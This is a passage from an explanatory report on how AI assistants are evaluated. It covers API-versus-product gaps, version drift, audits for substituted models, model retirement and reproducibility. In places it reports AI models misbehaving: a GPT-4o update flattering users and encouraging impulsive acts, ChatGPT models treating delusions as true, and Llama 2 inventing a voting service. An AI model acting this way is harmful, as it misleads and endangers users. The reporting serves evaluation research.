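| GPT-5.3 Instant | 2.4 | 95.0 | 91.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Thinking | 1.9 | 96.8 | 95.2 |

The gaps on some tests are much larger than the averages. On AITA, where a higher score means less sycophancy, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% through the interface. AITA had the largest gap overall, about 12 points. The average gap on the other eight tests is about 2.4 points, which is a better guide to ordinary question answering. In a few cases, scores were higher through the interface. GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, scored about 3 points higher that way on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

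One of the largest gaps between the API and the interface is on WinoGrande, which tests whether a system can work out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. Conversation requires a similar skill, such as working out who "her" is in a follow-up question. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% through the interface, and its agreement between runs fell from 95.9% to 77.5%. If a system answers a question correctly with probability *p* on each run, two runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². If all the questions were equally uncertain, 77.5% agreement would mean that each answer through the interface had about a 13% chance of differing from the system's usual one, compared with about 2% through the API.

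Wang and colleagues point out that the gap for GPT-5.4 Thinking is about as large as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API, which they put at 4.5 points. Their detailed scores give a difference of about 3.9 points, which still supports the comparison. They also report a 9-point difference between these versions on WinoGrande, but the detailed scores are 94.4% and 94.0%, so the 9-point figure appears to be an error.

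The order of the systems also depended on whether they were tested through the API or the interface. For each test, Wang and colleagues calculated a rank correlation between the two orders, which is 1 if they are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The average was 0.52. The correlation was 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge where all the scores were between about 92% and 96%. GPT-5.4 Thinking came second of the seven systems on MMLU through the API and sixth through the interface.

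Even for two products from the same company, the ranking could differ between the API and the interface. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through the API (92.8% to 91.5%) but lower through the interface (90.8% to 93.9%).

### Whether API settings can reproduce the product

If hidden instructions or default settings caused the gaps, an evaluator could keep using the API by copying those instructions and settings. Wang and colleagues added hidden instructions to API requests for the five systems whose instructions had circulated publicly. Agreement between runs fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the interface's 94.8%, so the instructions may explain much of the inconsistency. They did not explain the lower accuracy, since the average absolute gap only fell from 6.5 to 6.4 points. But the circulated copies may have been incomplete or out of date, and the real instructions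 could have a larger effect.

The researchers also varied the sampling temperature, a related setting and the reasoning effort for four models on BBQ and HellaSwag. The sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy. Reasoning effort made a difference only for GPT-5.4 on HellaSwag, where accuracy varied by 2.2 points. The experiment did not include WinoGrande and AITA, which had the largest gaps, so reasoning effort could still be responsible for some of those gaps.

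A simpler explanation is that the product and the API sometimes used different models. Wang and colleagues had only public information for matching product names to API names, and one of their API names, gpt-5.3-chat-latest, is an alias. They don't attribute the gap to any one component. The cause matters less to a customer than the size of the gap, but an evaluator who doesn't know the cause can't correct an API score to predict the product's score.

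The study doesn't show that APIs give better answers than products in everyday use. The researchers turned web search off, but a customer who asks about this week's news may do better with ChatGPT's search than with an API model that has none. They also asked each question in a new chat, so they didn't test how the components affect a series of connected questions.

Testing the product is also slow. Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the services. At that rate, five runs of the 1,458 questions take about six days per system. Providers' terms of service may also forbid automated use of the website, even for research. These are good reasons to use the API, as long as the evaluator presents the result as a finding about the API.

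### Longer conversations with ChatGPT

Kirgis and colleagues did test connected conversations, but they studied whether ChatGPT encourages delusions and conspiracy theories, not how accurately it answers questions. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user. It opened with one of 14 prompts, for example about vaccines or UFOs, and continued without a fixed script for 20 turns. The researchers ran 56 of these conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using both the website and the API. For the website, research assistants copied every message across by hand.

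Two assistants graded each reply for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting that the user seek help. They rated the strength of each behaviour from 1 to 3. Their ratings correlated only moderately (0.52 on the overall measures), but the main findings were the same with either grader.

ChatGPT-4o showed almost twice as much harmful behaviour per turn through the API as on the website, where it referred users to outside help 40 times as often. ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat more harmful behaviour on the website, though the difference was smaller. An evaluator therefore can't apply the same correction to all API results, even for two models from the same company.

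ChatGPT-5 showed less harmful behaviour than ChatGPT-4o both on the website and through the API, but the size of its advantage differed. On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour as ChatGPT-5. Through the API, ChatGPT-4o was almost twice as bad as on the website and ChatGPT-5 was slightly better, so the ratio there must have been about six or more. A regulator who saw only the API results would have overestimated how much OpenAI had improved the product people were using.

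These gaps are striking because OpenAI's documentation presented the two API models as ways to evaluate the models behind ChatGPT. But the sample is small, with 14 conversations for each combination of model and route, and a simulated user may not behave like a troubled person. The 40-fold difference in referrals could change a lot with a few more conversations, because one of the two rates is very low.

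Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with SpiralBench's mid-August results on the same 14 prompts. They had based their own test on SpiralBench. In August, the model called gpt-5-chat-latest showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-5 graded both sets of conversations, so a switch from human to automatic grading can't explain the change.

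ChatGPT-4o's API results hardly changed over the same period. If a difference in procedure had caused the reversal, it would probably have affected both models. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI changed the model that the name referred to. A name ending in "latest" is an alias that can point to different versions over time, so Kirgis and colleagues go too far when they write that behaviour changed although the version stayed the same.

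### A dispute over voting questions

The difference between API and product became a public issue before the US midterm elections of November 2026. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) presented a large test by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Dewey Digital, the company that ran the test, took its questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and had collected 151,872 answers by late October. The test covered seven products: ChatGPT, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Perplexity, and Google's Gemini, AI Mode and the AI Overviews in its search results.

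In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how, when or where to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were outdated or wrong, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products contributed the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7%.

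Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got similar results on Claude's website. NPR reported both statements in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026).

Anthropic's objection is reasonable in principle, because companies add election information to their consumer products. OpenAI announced in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) that it would display voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works when people in the United States asked about voting. People also use consumer products to ask about elections. According to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026), more than 5% of US conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were specifically about elections or voting.

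How much the objection could explain depends on how many of Claude's answers came through the API. If half did, the API answers would have to have been wrong about 57% of the time for Claude's website to match ChatGPT's 10% error rate, because 10% and 57% average about one third, Claude's overall error rate. If nine tenths did, 36% would be enough. Gardner's announcement gives neither the share from each route nor separate error rates. With those figures and the number of answers behind them, readers could judge the objection and the reply.

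Some safeguards would not affect the measured error rate because they leave the model's text unchanged. In February 2024, Anthropic announced a trial in which election questions to Claude would trigger a pop-up directing users to TurboVote, a voting information site. An evaluator who marks only the text will count a wrong deadline as an error, even if the voter sees a link to the right information beside it. That is the right way to count the model's mistakes, but someone who wants to know whether voters are misled has to look at everything on the screen.

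*Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, a 2024 Proof News test of several models through their APIs, led to a similar argument. PBS reported that Gemini got nearly two thirds of its answers wrong, and that Meta's Llama 2 described a nonexistent service for voting by text message in California. Meta called the API-based analysis "meaningless". That is too dismissive, since the answer showed that Llama 2 could produce a dangerous falsehood, and other companies build products on the same models. But the test couldn't show how often users of Meta's own assistant would see such an answer.

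Other researchers avoid the dispute by describing the product and account they used. States United's *AI and Elections* tested ChatGPT with a free account, Google's AI in a private browser window, and Google's AI through an account with a history of browsing sites sceptical of elections. In all three conditions, the assistants did not consistently direct voters to their state's official election website. Between the study's two rounds, according to CyberScoop, Google's AI in the private window stopped writing summaries for election queries and gave only links. Because the study describes its conditions, readers can see that this change concerns one way of using Google's AI and need not assume that it applies to every user.

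Researchers who use an API can be equally clear about which system they tested. Akter, Yu and colleagues published an early comparison of Google's Gemini Pro with OpenAI's models and Mixtral, *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023). They named the API models they called and released their code so others could repeat the requests and look for mistakes. They found Gemini Pro slightly less accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave aggressive content filtering as one reason. Filters can therefore affect API results too, and a low score may partly reflect a provider's caution about which questions its model should answer.

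### What equal conditions can mean

Evaluators mean different things by the "equal conditions" that a fair comparison seems to require. One meaning is that every model gets the same settings, with identical instructions, no web search and the same reasoning effort. This helps a researcher learn how the models themselves differ. The API suits this kind of test because it lets the evaluator leave out most of the consumer product.

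Settings often have no common scale. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.4 accepted a reasoning effort of low, medium or high, while the two Claude models accepted a maximum number of tokens (words or word fragments). Nobody knows which number of tokens corresponds to "medium". Evaluators can't match temperatures either when they test models such as GPT-6 Astra. Identical instructions can also favour a model trained on similar ones.

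Another option is to test each product as its provider delivers it, which shows what an ordinary customer would get after signing up. The investigator in Lanzhou who queried eight assistants through their official websites took this approach. The evaluator should leave search and memory at their defaults for new customers, and state the plan and the date. The plans must also be comparable. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT Enterprise but Claude Pro and Google AI Pro, so they declined to compare the three companies.

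Gemini 3 Flash Fast and Gemini 3 Flash Thinking correspond to the same API model with low and high reasoning effort. Through the API, they scored almost the same on AA-Omniscience, at 63.1% and 63.2%. In the consumer product, Fast scored 53.3% and Thinking 61.5%, while GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 55.4% in ChatGPT. Someone comparing "Gemini" with "ChatGPT" on these consumer-product scores could therefore put either one first, depending on which Gemini option they had selected.

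The remaining option is to configure each system to perform as well as it can. A hospital that plans to build its own question-answering service has little use for results from the default settings, because its engineers will write instructions, connect the system to the hospital's documents and choose the reasoning effort. For a fair comparison, the evaluators should spend similar time improving each system and report what each answer costs, since more reasoning usually costs more. They also need to choose the settings using questions that are not in the test. Otherwise, a system may come out ahead only because they tried more settings for it and one happened to suit the test.

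## How changing versions limit a result

A test result describes a system only as it was on the test date, even if the evaluator records the product, plan, settings and date. A buyer may read the result months later, after the provider has changed or withdrawn the system. How useful the result still is depends on the kind of change.

### Four kinds of change

In the simplest case, the provider announces a new version under a new name. OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 did not affect any result about GPT-6 Astra, which kept its own name. Anyone can repeat a test of the older version for as long as the provider offers it.

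When a provider moves an alias to a newer version, developers who use the alias get different answers without changing anything. An evaluator who recorded the alias and the query dates can often work out which version answered, because providers tend to publish the date of the move. But someone who repeats the test with the same alias after the move will be testing a different model.

Sometimes a provider changes a system without changing its name, and either does not mention the change or explains it only weeks later. The evaluator's notes then look the same whether the test took place before or after the change. Version drift means a change over time in the behaviour of a system that keeps its name, and it covers both moved aliases and unannounced changes.

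Finally, the provider can retire a model. Outsiders can't repeat a test on a closed model after it is retired, so a mistake in the original study may never be found, though retirement doesn't make the earlier result false.

### GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in 2023

The best-known evidence of version drift comes from Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They used OpenAI's API to put the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the two models behind ChatGPT at the time. They set the temperature to 0.1 to limit variation in the answers between runs.

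One task was to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. Another was to count the "happy numbers" in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1. For example, 13 becomes 1 + 9 = 10, which becomes 1 + 0 = 1. On both tasks, the researchers told the models to think step by step. They also asked the models to write programs to solve 50 coding problems, and submitted the programs to a website that tests code automatically.

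| Task (% correct) | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or not | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting happy numbers | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Programs, exactly as the model wrote them | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Programs, after removing any text that isn't code | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

GPT-4 was 34 points ahead of GPT-3.5 on questions about prime numbers in March and 25 points behind it in June. Their order also reversed on questions about happy numbers. A ranking based on either task would have been out of date within three months.

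The task closest to conversational question answering used HotpotQA, a corpus of questions that require information from more than one source. A program built with the LangChain software let each model search Wikipedia before answering. GPT-4's answers matched the reference answer 1.2% of the time in March and 37.8% in June. GPT-3.5's score fell by almost nine points over the same period, so it must have been higher than GPT-4's in March.

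At least part of GPT-4's gain over three months came from better formatting, so the model probably learned less than the gain suggests. In one example, the March version correctly found that two politicians were both Democrats, but its reply was not in the format the program required. The program returned an error message, which counted as a wrong answer.

Many answers can also change even when the average changes little. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% in the March version to 82.4% in the June version, but 12.2% of its answers changed. If every change was to or from the correct option, the June version got about 8% of the questions newly wrong and 4% newly right. A doctor who had checked the March version on particular questions could not assume that the June version would answer them the same way.

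These results matter for *The Battle of LLMs* because its GPT-4 scores, given their likely date, probably come from the March version or one close to it. OpenAI had released the June version almost a year before the ranking appeared.

Chen and colleagues could compare the March and June versions only because OpenAI offered both at the same time as dated snapshots, so their study is not evidence of an unannounced change.

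### Whether GPT-4 lost an ability

Many people took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study showed that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, not that it had lost any capability. A capability is something a model can do with the right prompt, and behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. They argue that models acquire capabilities in the first and most expensive phase of training, which developers don't repeat for an update. The cheaper training that follows can bring out a capability or suppress it.

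Narayanan and Kapoor also found a flaw in the first version of the study, which had tested the models on 500 numbers that were all prime. When they tried 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". A model that almost always gives the same answer can score nearly 100% or nearly zero on a test containing only primes, even if it can't tell whether a number is prime.

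Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, and the table above gives the revised results. These confirm the objection for the June version, which called 98.7% of all the numbers composite. It was right about 99.8% of the composites and 2.4% of the primes. Its overall score was 51.1% mainly because half the numbers were composite.

The March version of GPT-4's 84.0% looks more like a real ability, because a model that gave the same answer every time would score 50%, but a simple rule could do almost as well. Chen and colleagues drew the revised test's composite numbers at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are easy to identify because they end in an even digit or a 5. A program that called those numbers composite and all the others prime would score 83.7%.

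Narayanan and Kapoor had used only products of two primes, both above 30, and about 5% of the composites in the range meet that condition. Both sets of results are therefore consistent with a model that checks the last digit and otherwise guesses "prime". The written reasoning does not rule this out. Chen and colleagues examined eight of the March version's replies and found the logic mostly sound, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the model could list the possible factors without showing any division. When it did try to divide, it also made mistakes, such as stating that 4,323 is not a multiple of 3.

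The clearest change was in whether GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning. In March, telling it to think step by step raised its accuracy on prime numbers from 59.6% to 84.0%. In June, the same instruction made almost no difference (51.0% without it, 51.1% with it) because the model did not follow it and gave a one-word answer. The average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. Narayanan and Kapoor reproduced this result.

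The missing steps do not explain the whole decline, since the June version also did worse than the March version when neither had been told to reason. But they show why a fixed prompt is a poor test of capability. In a summary of their work from October 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor write that slightly different prompts were needed to bring the capability out. To settle the question for prime numbers, someone would have had to test the June version with a range of prompts.

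The programming results support the distinction more strongly. GPT-4's programs passed less often in June because it had started putting formatting marks around them, which the testing website could not run. With the marks removed, its success rate rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. James Zou, one of the study's authors, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*).

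Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that the study doesn't show that GPT-4 became less capable. But as they acknowledge, a change in behaviour can disrupt users just as much as a loss of capability. A company that passed GPT-4's code straight to another program would have seen most of it fail in June, even though the code had improved. Product comparisons usually use one prompt per question, so they measure behaviour, and a ranking can change even when no model has gained or lost an ability.

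### Updates and faults since 2023

Since then, providers have disclosed several changes that users could not identify from the product's name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that began on 24 April 2025 and reached all users the next day. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the hidden instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

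An evaluator who tested ChatGPT throughout that week could have collected replies from the old version, the new version, the new version with different instructions, and the old version again, all under the name GPT-4o. The evaluator would have had no notice of the update, because OpenAI expected its effects to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, about one every two to three months, all under the same name. Their effect on factual accuracy is less clear. OpenAI's own tests of the April update had generally looked good, so a comparison on a corpus such as CoQA might not have detected the change.

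Answers can also get worse by accident, as when faults in Anthropic's servers affected several Claude models. According to the company's dates, given in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one fault affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September 2025 and became more common from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) also lists the older model Opus 3 as affected.

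According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, some requests went to the wrong servers, some replies contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose weaker responses more often than it should have. Anthropic admitted taking too long to notice these problems. In a statement that Willison quotes, it denied that it ever lowers quality to cope with high demand.

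Using a dated snapshot offers little protection against this kind of fault, because the servers can spoil the output of a model that hasn't changed. A small test may also fail to reveal the fault. If it affects 2% of replies, a test of 200 questions will include about four faulty replies, and the evaluator would probably attribute them to the model.

In spring 2026, Anthropic received six weeks of complaints about Claude Code, its programming assistant, and traced them to three changes in its products. On 4 March, for example, it had lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because users were waiting too long for replies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected a different group of users on its own schedule, so people reported very different symptoms.

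Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April. They never affected the API or the model's weights, so an evaluator who tested Claude through the API would have found nothing wrong, even though the customers' complaints were justified. Outsiders know the causes of these incidents only because the companies explained them, so the published cases can't show how common such changes are.

### The disputed GPT-4o snapshot

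A snapshot should at least be safe from deliberate updates, since OpenAI promises that for a pinned model it "won't make changes that impact the outputs". Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) quote this promise in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* but note that nobody has shown how well it holds in practice.

Liu reported in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (June 2026) that the model snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 had changed. Liu used this snapshot as a judge. Another model answered questions using one of 11 strategies, such as reasoning from first principles or drawing analogies, and the judge compared each answer with one from a standard strategy. The software then used the winning strategies more often.

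Liu measured how far strategies learned on one kind of task carried over to another, on a scale where 0 means no effect and values above about 0.5 are substantial. The average over eight runs was 1.18 in May, but in June, with the same snapshot and procedure, all eight runs gave exactly zero. Liu concludes that an unannounced update is the only plausible explanation.

Other explanations are plausible. Liu reached the snapshot through api2d, a third-party service that could have passed the requests to a different model. Liu's software could also have failed to receive or read the judge's verdicts. Without any verdicts, it would never have adjusted its strategies, and the carry-over would have been exactly zero every time. A judge with new preferences would more likely have produced small, uneven numbers. In a separate analysis, Liu treated some GPT-4o results that were also zero as a data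 error and excluded them.

On 27 June, Liu tested the same snapshot through a different service, DMXAPI, and the effect returned to about its original size. If OpenAI had permanently changed the snapshot, the effect should have stayed at zero. A temporary fault at the first service or in Liu's software fits the evidence better than an update by OpenAI. A simultaneous test through OpenAI's official API would have helped to distinguish these explanations. Liu lists the DMXAPI run as a replication on the official API, but writes elsewhere in the paper that nobody had attempted one.

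### How outsiders test for change

The simplest way to look for version drift is to ask the same questions at intervals. Because a system can give different answers without any update, the evaluator also needs to know how often answers change when the same version is asked again. Chen and colleagues checked this for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. The March version gave different answers to 2.8% of the questions when asked twice, and the June version to 7.0%. Between the two versions, 27% of the answers differed, far more than repetition alone would produce.

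Kaplan (2026) develops this idea into a fuller method in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The method begins with a null test, which compares two sets of answers from the same unchanged model. The difference should be close to zero, and its size shows how much apparent drift is only noise. Kaplan then changes the model by known amounts to find the smallest change the test can detect.

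Kaplan tried the method on two small open-weight models trained on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. The test detected shifts of a few percentage points in dispositions such as willingness to comply with harmful requests. Most of the noise came from the models' own variability rather than from the model that graded the answers, so asking more questions would improve the test more than finding a better grader.

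Reasoning before answering hid the change almost completely in one of the models until 90% of the advice used in training was harmful. With reasoning turned off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew. An evaluator who tests a system at only one reasoning setting could therefore miss a change that appears at another. Kaplan made all these changes deliberately, so the study does not show how well the method would detect an ordinary update to a much larger commercial model.

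Kaplan also recommends reporting how large a change could have gone unnoticed. Suppose an evaluator repeats *n* independent questions and no answer changes. If an update had altered a share *q* of all such answers, the chance of seeing no change would be (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*. After 100 unchanged answers, the evaluator can be fairly confident that no more than about 3% of all such answers have changed, but can't conclude that the system is the same. Testing 100 rewordings of one question would not support the 3% limit, because the answers would not be independent.

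Other tests check whether two endpoints (addresses to which developers send requests) provide the same model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares an API with a copy of the model on the auditor's own computer. For each prompt, the auditor collects one reply from the API and many from the local copy, scores each reply by how unlikely its words are under the local model, and ranks the API's reply among the others. If the two models are the same, the API's reply is equally likely to take any rank, so over many prompts the ranks should be evenly spread.

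This test requires the weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT-4. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, avoid this requirement by comparing a reseller's endpoint with the provider's official one. They ask about obscure facts near the limit of the official model's knowledge that it still answers the same way every time. The answer doesn't have to be right. A model might, for instance, always give the same wrong capacity for a small stadium, and a substitute model would be unlikely to repeat the mistake.

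In tests with 16 models, the method detected all 155 cases in which a model was replaced by one from the same or a lower price tier, and it raised no false alarms when the model was genuine. Fang and colleagues also checked 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and found that seven did not match the official model. This finding makes it more plausible that an intermediary could explain a result like Liu's, although the researchers do not report testing the services Liu used.

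An auditor who compares a reseller with the official endpoint on the same day can't detect a change in the official endpoint. That requires answers saved from before the change. A mismatch between the reseller and the official endpoint also doesn't prove fraud, because honest companies run the same model with different settings.

*API-TAIL* (2026) shows how much such differences matter. It tested 26 apparently honest endpoints for two open-weight models and adjusted its statistical threshold for variations in settings. After that adjustment, the method of Zhu and colleagues and another earlier test had no power, with 200 requests, to detect an endpoint that secretly sent 10% of requests to another model. The paper's own method detected the main substitutes at rates between 33% and 100%, but it needs the model's weights and completely missed one substitute under ordinary user settings.

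Simpler methods of identifying models can look reliable on the cases used to develop them and then fail on new ones. Many APIs report how many tokens a prompt contains, and related models often split text into tokens in the same way. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) used these counts to judge whether two endpoints ran models from the same family. The method classified all 12 development pairs correctly. Of 12 new pairs, six did not provide enough data. The other six included four same-family pairs, and the method missed two of them.

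### When the model is gone

None of these tests can help once a closed model has been retired. In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) found 8,931 mentions of specific models in the abstracts of 5,242 medical papers. In 41.6% of the mentions, the provider had retired the model by the time the paper appeared or was due to retire it within two years. Commercial models accounted for 78% of all mentions, and more than half of those were in this group.

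Only 2.9% of the mentions were of models already retired by publication, but the share was much higher for some models. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and 57 of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement. The overall figures probably understate the problem, because Wolfrath and colleagues left out papers that gave only a general name, such as "Claude" or "ChatGPT", for which nobody can look up a retirement date.

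Most of the systems tested in *The Battle of LLMs* are also no longer available. The table combines the dates that Wolfrath and colleagues collected in July 2026 with Mistral's records. Rangapur and Rangapur did not identify exact versions, so the middle column lists likely candidates.

| Name in the study | Possible version | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Retirement scheduled for 23 October 2026 |
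| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Retirement scheduled for 23 October 2026 |
| Claude | Claude 2 | Retired 21 July 2025 |
| Claude | Claude 3 Opus | Retired 5 January 2026 |
| Gemini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Retired 24 September 2025 |
| Mixtral | Mixtral 8x7B or 8x22B | Withdrawn from Mistral's service 30 March 2025, weights still available |

Hosted open-weight models can disappear even faster. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight models on a commercial hosting service by how consistently they identified the structure of a prompt. Sarkar finished the measurements on 11 June 2026. By 17 August, the service had withdrawn four of the eight models, and ten of the 15 that the study names.

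Others may still be able to run those models from downloaded weights, but one has 671 billion parameters, too many for most research groups' hardware. Sarkar could still check the original analysis using 293 raw outputs saved from the study, which would not have been possible with average scores alone.

### What happened when researchers repeated published studies

Angermeir and colleagues tested how many published results they could reproduce. They examined 85 articles from two software engineering conferences in 2024, of which 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, and only five were fit to run again. The researchers repeated all or part of each of the five studies, up to 30 times where their budget allowed.

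They could not fully reproduce any of the five studies. They reproduced most of the results they retested in two studies, but failed to reproduce most or all of them in the other three. The table gives examples, with the range containing the middle 95% of values from the repeated runs.

| Task and measure | Original result | Range in repeated runs |
|---|---|---|
| Translating programs from Python, % successful | 79.9 | 45.6–55.3 |
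| Translating programs from Go, % successful | 85.5 | 50.1–54.5 |
| Summarising Java code, similarity score | 16.96 | 18.95–19.63 |
| Summarising PHP code, similarity score | 19.99 | 16.62–17.01 |
| Finding security flaws, precision (%) with one prompt | 75.2 | 53.1–81.5 |

The translation results differ by about 30 points. The original researchers reported only that they used GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose a version themselves, the June 2023 snapshot. The original researchers may have used a different one, and other differences in the set-up could also have contributed, but nobody can tell without knowing the original version.

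In the code summary study, a conclusion changed as well as the scores. The original researchers found that their method of adding information to the prompt improved summaries of Java, Python and PHP code. When Angermeir and colleagues repeated the test with what may have been a newer version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method still improved the Java summaries slightly but made the Python and PHP summaries worse. They suspect that the newer version needs different prompts. An assistant's place in a ranking could also depend on its version if the evaluators developed their prompts with an earlier one.

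The result on security flaws counts as reproduced because 75.2% lies within the range. But the range is so wide that many other results would have counted too, so the reproduction is weak evidence that the original figure was accurate.

Missing code and data were a bigger obstacle than changing models. Of the 85 articles, 35 provided no code or data and another 15 provided too little to use. Retired models caused problems in at least four of the 18 studies that had looked complete. To repeat a test, other researchers therefore need the questions, prompts and scoring code as well as the exact model version.

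### What evaluators should record

Guidelines for research with language models recommend reporting much of the missing information. Angermeir and colleagues used software engineering guidelines they had contributed to when checking whether articles reported the exact model version, the temperature and related settings, the prompts, and how the researchers dealt with limits on the length of text a model can process. Sarkar notes that the same guidelines also recommend recording the full exchanges with the model. Medicine has its own checklists, including TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM.

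Authors often leave these details out. Eight of the 85 software articles did not name the model, using descriptions such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". Fifty reported their prompts, 29 the temperature and 22 how they handled length limits. Ten of the 18 studies that seemed complete did not specify the exact version in their code. The review by Huo and colleagues showed that medical researchers did worse.

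Wolfrath and colleagues want journals to require a full model identifier, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, much as clinical studies must report a drug's lot number. They also suggest a standard field for the query date. The date is especially important for a consumer product that doesn't display its version, because it may be the only way to connect a result with an update or fault the provider discloses later.

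Better reporting does not guarantee that a result can be reproduced. Angermeir and colleagues found no link between recording the exact version and reproducing the result, although five studies are too few to detect one.

### Keeping an open-weight model in the comparison

An evaluator can keep one model in a comparison fixed by including an open-weight model and saving a copy. Suppose an evaluator tests a commercial assistant and Mixtral in January, then repeats the test in June with the same questions, the same model judge and the saved copy of Mixtral. The assistant's score falls from 80 to 74, and Mixtral's from 61 to 57. Since Mixtral is unchanged, its lower score suggests that the test itself has changed, which may also explain part of the assistant's fall.

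Mixtral has not changed, so its four-point fall must have another cause, such as chance or an update to the judge. If that cause lowered the assistant's score by the same amount, only two of the assistant's six lost points reflect a change in the assistant. In general, if the assistant's scores are *A*₁ and *A*₂ and the fixed model's scores are *F*₁ and *F*₂, the estimated change in the assistant is (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*F*₂ − *F*₁).

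The assumption of an equal effect can fail if, for example, the judge now marks long replies more harshly, which would lower a wordy assistant's score more than a brief one's. If the evaluator has saved the January replies, the June judge can mark them again, and any difference from the original marks must come from the judging. Liu describes a related method, from Li's *Who Drifted: the System or the Judge?* (2026), that uses fixed reference points to tell whether the assistant or the judge has changed and identified the right cause in all 240 trials.

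An evaluator who tests a saved copy of a model has to run it with the same software, numerical precision and settings each time. A hosted version is not a safe substitute because the host can change the settings or withdraw the model, as Sarkar found. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend storing the weights in a permanent archive alongside the paper.

A fixed model can also connect studies from different years. If one team tests today's assistants and another tests next year's, and both use the same questions and include the same copy of Mixtral, readers can compare how far each assistant was ahead of it. Rangapur and Rangapur included Mixtral, and their study could have allowed this comparison with the assistants of 2026 if they had recorded which Mixtral they used and how they ran it.

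## How test questions reach training data and alter a ranking

A saved copy of Mixtral will answer CoQA's questions much the same way next year, but it may be reproducing some answers from its training data instead of finding them in the passages. This can happen when the training data contains test questions, answers or close variants, which researchers call contamination. Contamination distorts a ranking mainly when it helps some systems more than others.

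### What the training data can contain

Sometimes the training data include only the passage behind a question. On CoQA this gives a model little advantage, because every system receives the passage during the test anyway. On DialFact and FaVIQ, where a system judges claims against Wikipedia, a model that has learned the relevant article will do better. But this is hard to call cheating, because those tests partly measure knowledge of Wikipedia.

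Training on a test question together with its answer helps a model most directly, because the model can then repeat the answer. A model can also learn from the question alone, which shows what the test asks about and how. A paraphrase or translation can carry the same information, and developers won't find it by searching their data for exact copies of test questions.

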